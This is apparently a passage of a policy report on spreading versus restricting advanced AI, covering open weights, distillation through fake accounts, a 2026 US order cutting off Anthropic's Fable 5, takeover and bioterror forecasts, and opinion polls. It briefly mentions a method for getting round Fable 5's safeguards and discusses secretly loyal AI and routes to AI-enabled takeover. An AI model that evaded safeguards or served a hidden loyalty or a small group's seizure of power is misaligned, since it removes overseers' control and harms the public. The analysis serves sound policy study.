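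The draft may have influenced Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, but Zhipu took its precautions two months earlier. The government probably has motives besides safety. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Rules written for that reason could let the Chinese state keep capabilities that everyone else loses.

### Copying a closed model through its own service

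Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, training their own models on its answers. Spreading the requests over many accounts makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a July post for the company why distillation worries him. It takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American leaders, but can't help them catch up or pull ahead.

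Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, made a similar accusation about Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The dates leave little time for this. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and switched it off on 12 June, and foreign customers got it back only on 1 July, fifteen days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot might still have used Fable's answers late in training, or answers from older Claude models throughout. Both accusers have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms and the US government wants American companies to stay ahead.

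If Anthropic's claim is even roughly right, competitors copy some of the abilities of a closed model with millions of users, and may then publish them. Limiting a model to 50 vetted partners makes copying harder, but almost nobody else can then use it for defence.

### When the US government cut off access

Users of a hosted model can lose access to it suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

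According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In what the company had seen, the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, and the government may have known more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the method exposed much more serious abilities, including writing working attacks.

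On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July foreign customers regained Fable 5 with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski say that some businesses had to stop mid-task and that customers usually had no right to compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

The cut-off lasted 19 days and did not affect Anthropic's older models, so the direct harm was probably modest. Still, it showed that even allied governments can lose a hosted model without warning, which is good evidence for one part of the case for dispersal. An organisation with a downloaded model could have used that instead, though it would probably have been months behind Fable 5. But if Fable 5 had been dangerous, only hosted access would have let the government stop its use. Anthropic did not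 dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not come from a fair and transparent legal process.

According to two people who spoke to CNBC, the Trump administration went further in July and began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC report, also includes a denial from a White House official, who said the government does not approve releases. If the report is right, one government can now decide which companies and foreign countries get the best AI. This is the risk Hadshar pointed out, that closer government oversight of AI companies might give officials more power to abuse.

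Woodward and Rogoyski expect such cut-offs to push other countries towards substitutes, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Leading AI models may be harder to duplicate, because two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. Many countries instead rely on Chinese open models as insurance, but China could stop publishing new ones. The copies these countries already have would keep working but slowly become outdated.

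### Open models for dissidents

People who oppose a dictatorship have a reason to avoid any company that keeps records. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company, where a government can demand them and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because she has no card from a bank that the company accepts. A model on her own computer needs no account and sends nothing to a provider.

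Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI with the Human Rights Foundation. He says they have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples show that AI helps groups with few staff, but not that the groups ran models on their own computers. Gladstein admits that local AI is still at an early stage. Models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. A good gaming computer can run a much better model, but many dissidents do not own one.

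Authoritarian governments can download the same models, and they have more hardware and staff than dissidents do. An open model could help them read intercepted messages or identify protesters, and no provider would notice. Wide access would help dissidents on balance if they gained more from privacy than governments gained from another tool. That seems plausible because large states have other ways to get AI, but nobody has measured it.

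Gladstein's argument also does not justify publishing everything. Planning a protest, translating testimony and building a website take general ability, but not the ability to break into a power station or help design a pathogen. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with more of the dangerous abilities removed, would serve most of these purposes. But some activists need security skills, for example to check their phones for spyware, and filtering might remove those too.

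### The open-weights letter

The dispute became public on 24 July 2026, when 25 companies and groups asked the US government not to restrict open weights. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text.

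Much of the letter is about prosperity. The signatories argue that open models give small firms and universities affordable AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. They concede that nobody can control weights after publication and that altered copies are difficult to trace. On safety, they mainly argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and correct weaknesses in a model they can examine. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

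Amodei agreed with much of this, but not with the claims about safety. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' examples come mostly from software, so both sides could be right about their own field.

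He also denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop attackers, he argued, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He proposed three other measures:

- stricter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
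- action against large-scale distillation
- compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two would slow the developers who publish most of the leading open models, so they would reduce dispersal without banning it. The third would not restrict open models in advance, but a model that failed might stay unpublished.

Financial interests explain some of the positions, though they don't show which side is right about safety. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker competition. Amodei acknowledged this but denied that it was his aim. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic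 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as critical of open weights, but OpenAI signed the letter within days.

The US government was divided too. Sacks had publicly supported open weights, while Kratsios and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were accusing Chinese firms of theft. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctioning Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. The officials dropped these ideas for the time being after technology companies objected, and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

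On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls this a setback for Amodei. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours and hold back innovation. The exemption is also partly practical, because a Chinese developer has little reason to submit its models to an American test. But testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because an engineered disease would threaten its own population too.

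## Expert forecasts and opinion surveys

Nobody has yet used AI to take over the world or start an epidemic, so any estimate of how likely these disasters are rests on judgement. In 2025, a panel of 68 people estimated the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, and in November 2026, one author estimated the risk of an AI-enabled takeover. Pollsters have also asked Americans whom they would trust to make decisions about advanced AI.

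### The chance that a few people control the future

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous author nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, which produced the report on AI-enabled coups.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so doubting either assumption would lower the figure. If, for illustration, superintelligence had an 80 per cent chance of arriving and developers then had a 50 per cent chance of making it obedient, the 23 per cent estimate would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. The possibility of a small group taking control with weaker AI would add to this.

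The outcome is more extreme than a coup. Hadshar points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government might still be far from controlling the future.

The essay sets out several routes to this outcome and gives each one a probability. Only one group can end up in control, so if each possible outcome belongs to a single route, the total is the sum of the routes, much as the chance that a British horse wins a race is the sum of the chances of all the British horses. More than half of the total involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

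- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI
- the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.

Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because its government is likely to notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to step in. The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, shows how quickly a government can act. A head of government who wants to take over has no government above them to step in. In an earlier report, Forethought judged company heads the most likely people to build secretly loyal AI. Both judgements could be right if such loyalty is hard to hide from a government.

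If nonplus is right, putting all advanced AI under one national government would give control of it to the kind of person who accounts for most of the risk. Guarding against one of the two largest routes can also make the other more likely. A democracy that wants to stay ahead of an autocracy may bring its government and its leading AI companies closer together, which is how the second route begins. Giving the public access to AI does little to prevent either route unless it also makes the head of government easier to remove or refuse.

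The numbers themselves are weak evidence. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a judgement into parts can expose a bad assumption, but small errors in the parts can produce a large error in the result. If a takeover requires three things to happen, with chances of 30, 50 and 50 per cent, multiplying them gives 7.5 per cent. Raising each chance by ten points gives 14.4 per cent, almost twice as much, and nobody can judge such chances to within ten points. The essay therefore gives wide ranges.

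A panel of experts would be better than one author but hard to assemble. Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on this risk, and says the experts she and her colleagues consulted disagree about what matters most. Some stress the seizure of institutions, others the wealth that AI could bring its owners, and others the public's loss of reliable information about what is happening.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former team lead at Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, and he thinks economic and political forces could cause it even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. His estimate is compatible with the 23 per cent, because humanity could lose control of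 its future without any small group gaining it.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to attaching precise-looking probabilities to AI catastrophes. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental disaster, want analysts to examine the actual paths to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics. They expect new risks to look much like old ones and to need less sweeping remedies. They also say they have no special knowledge of AI. Their objection applies more to the figure of 23 per cent than to the essay, which lists the routes to catastrophe and what stands in the way of each, close to what they ask for. The ordering of the routes is probably more reliable than any of the percentages, because it rests on the fact that governments have armies and police and companies do not.

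### The chance of an epidemic that people cause

The best forecast of misuse by many people is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which the institute calls the largest study yet of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

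The median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year without new AI capabilities. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5 per cent, if AI reached certain levels, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

They also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. The median estimate fell to about 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Together, these measures would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added to the estimate.

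The combined figure does not separate the effect of screening DNA orders from the effect of keeping model weights private. This matters for dispersal because publishing the weights would remove most of the protection if it comes mainly from keeping them private, but little of it if it comes mainly from screening.

Most of the panel expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had apparently already reached it when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test. Good open models have trailed closed ones by months rather than years in the areas that researchers have measured. If virology is similar, people have probably been able to download a model that meets the threshold for some time.

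The risk may not have risen to 1.5 per cent, because the experts were judging what a high test score would mean in practice, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that they may have overestimated this. But that trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and it used models that are now more than a year old. The panel underestimated how soon AI would score highly on the test and may have overestimated how much a high score would raise the risk. These two errors would push its estimate in opposite directions.

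*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures with a simple model of lone attackers, based on past cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. In this model, if AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent.

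The report equates this rise with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the added 0.85 per cent gives about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on how deadly an epidemic would be. It depends just as much on the assumed ten-point increase. The laboratory trial showed no sign of such an increase, and its tasks fell well short of making influenza. Because the model relies partly on expert opinion, its agreement with the panel is only modest support for either.

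A decade without such an epidemic would tell us very little about which estimate was right. The world would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, and an 86 per cent chance if it were 1.5 per cent. The past is not much help either, because the last half-century contains a clear case only if we count the influenza pandemic of 1977, which some scientists trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial. That pandemic would also have been an accident. The forecast is for "human-caused" epidemics, which taken literally includes accidents, so not all of the 0.3 per cent is misuse.

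### Why 23 per cent and 1.5 per cent are not comparable

The forecast for domination by a few is about fifteen times as high as the one for an epidemic, but the two measure such different things that it would be a mistake to treat this ratio as their relative likelihood.

| | Control by fewer than 25 people | Human-caused epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Nearly everyone loses any say over the future | More than 100,000 people die |
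| Period | No single year; superintelligence arrives this century | One year, 2028 |
| Conditions | Superintelligence arrives and obeys its controllers | AI matches expert virologists, without the extra safeguards |
| Who judged | One author | The median of 46 experts |

The difference in time span alone could reverse the order. A total chance of 23 per cent, spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, comes to about 0.35 per cent a year. A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent would add up to about 67 per cent over the same period. Neither conversion is a forecast, because the danger of a takeover would probably be concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence, and nobody on the panel said that the risk for 2028 would stay the same for the rest of the century.

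Severity supports the opposite conclusion. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, which is 12,000 times the panel's threshold of 100,000. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but the world would recover, while rule by 25 people with obedient superintelligence might never end. The panel's estimate is therefore little guide to the catastrophes that worry Bostrom most, and the chance of an epidemic that killed 1.2 billion people must be smaller than 1.5 per cent.

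The estimates also assume different stages of AI development. AI met the condition for the epidemic estimate in 2025, if the virology test is a fair measure, whereas superintelligence that reliably obeys its controllers does not exist. According to Hadshar, AI researchers in a survey gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. Many people expect this much sooner.

Whether to spread AI widely depends on how much wider access would raise one risk and lower the other, which even two perfectly comparable numbers would not show. The panel partly addressed this for epidemics by estimating the effect of safeguards. The single figure of 23 per cent for domination does not measure how wider access would change that risk.

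### What the public wants

Pollsters rarely ask about publishing a model's weights, which most people have probably never heard of. The closest question comes from a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter rules. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful, controlled approach" over moving forward as fast as possible. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This wording makes that answer much more attractive, because it mentions terrorists but not the hospitals, small firms or dissidents who might use the same tools. The poll therefore shows little beyond public opposition to arming terrorists.

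The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should determine the development of AI at expert level and beyond. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that American voters now fear big technology companies more than big government, though very conservative voters still fear government more, by 11 points.

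A poll from February 2026 seems to point the other way. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 67 per cent thought private technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagreed. The poll took place during a dispute over whether Anthropic could refuse the US military some uses of its models, and 47 per cent called penalising the company government overreach, against 29 per cent who called it necessary for national security. People can consistently hold both views, because they may want authority divided, with officials restraining companies and companies able to refuse officials.

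Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65 per cent said the government had done too little, including majorities of both main parties. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. How much regulation people support depends on the alternatives they are offered, as the three choices in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) show.

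| Poll | Sample | Options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| The same | The same | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| The same | The same | A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Companies may rule out uses such as domestic surveillance, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% |
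| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Whether the government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% said yes |

Support for a ban was 63 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 86 per cent of people, including 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats, agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is the result most relevant to open weights, although the question did not mention them, because no developer can guarantee an off switch for a model whose weights are public. But people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks, and an off switch could give whoever holds it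 power over everyone who depends on the system. It would be better to ask people who should hold the switch.

The respondents in all of these polls were American, but some of the most widely used open models come from China, and people download them all over the world.
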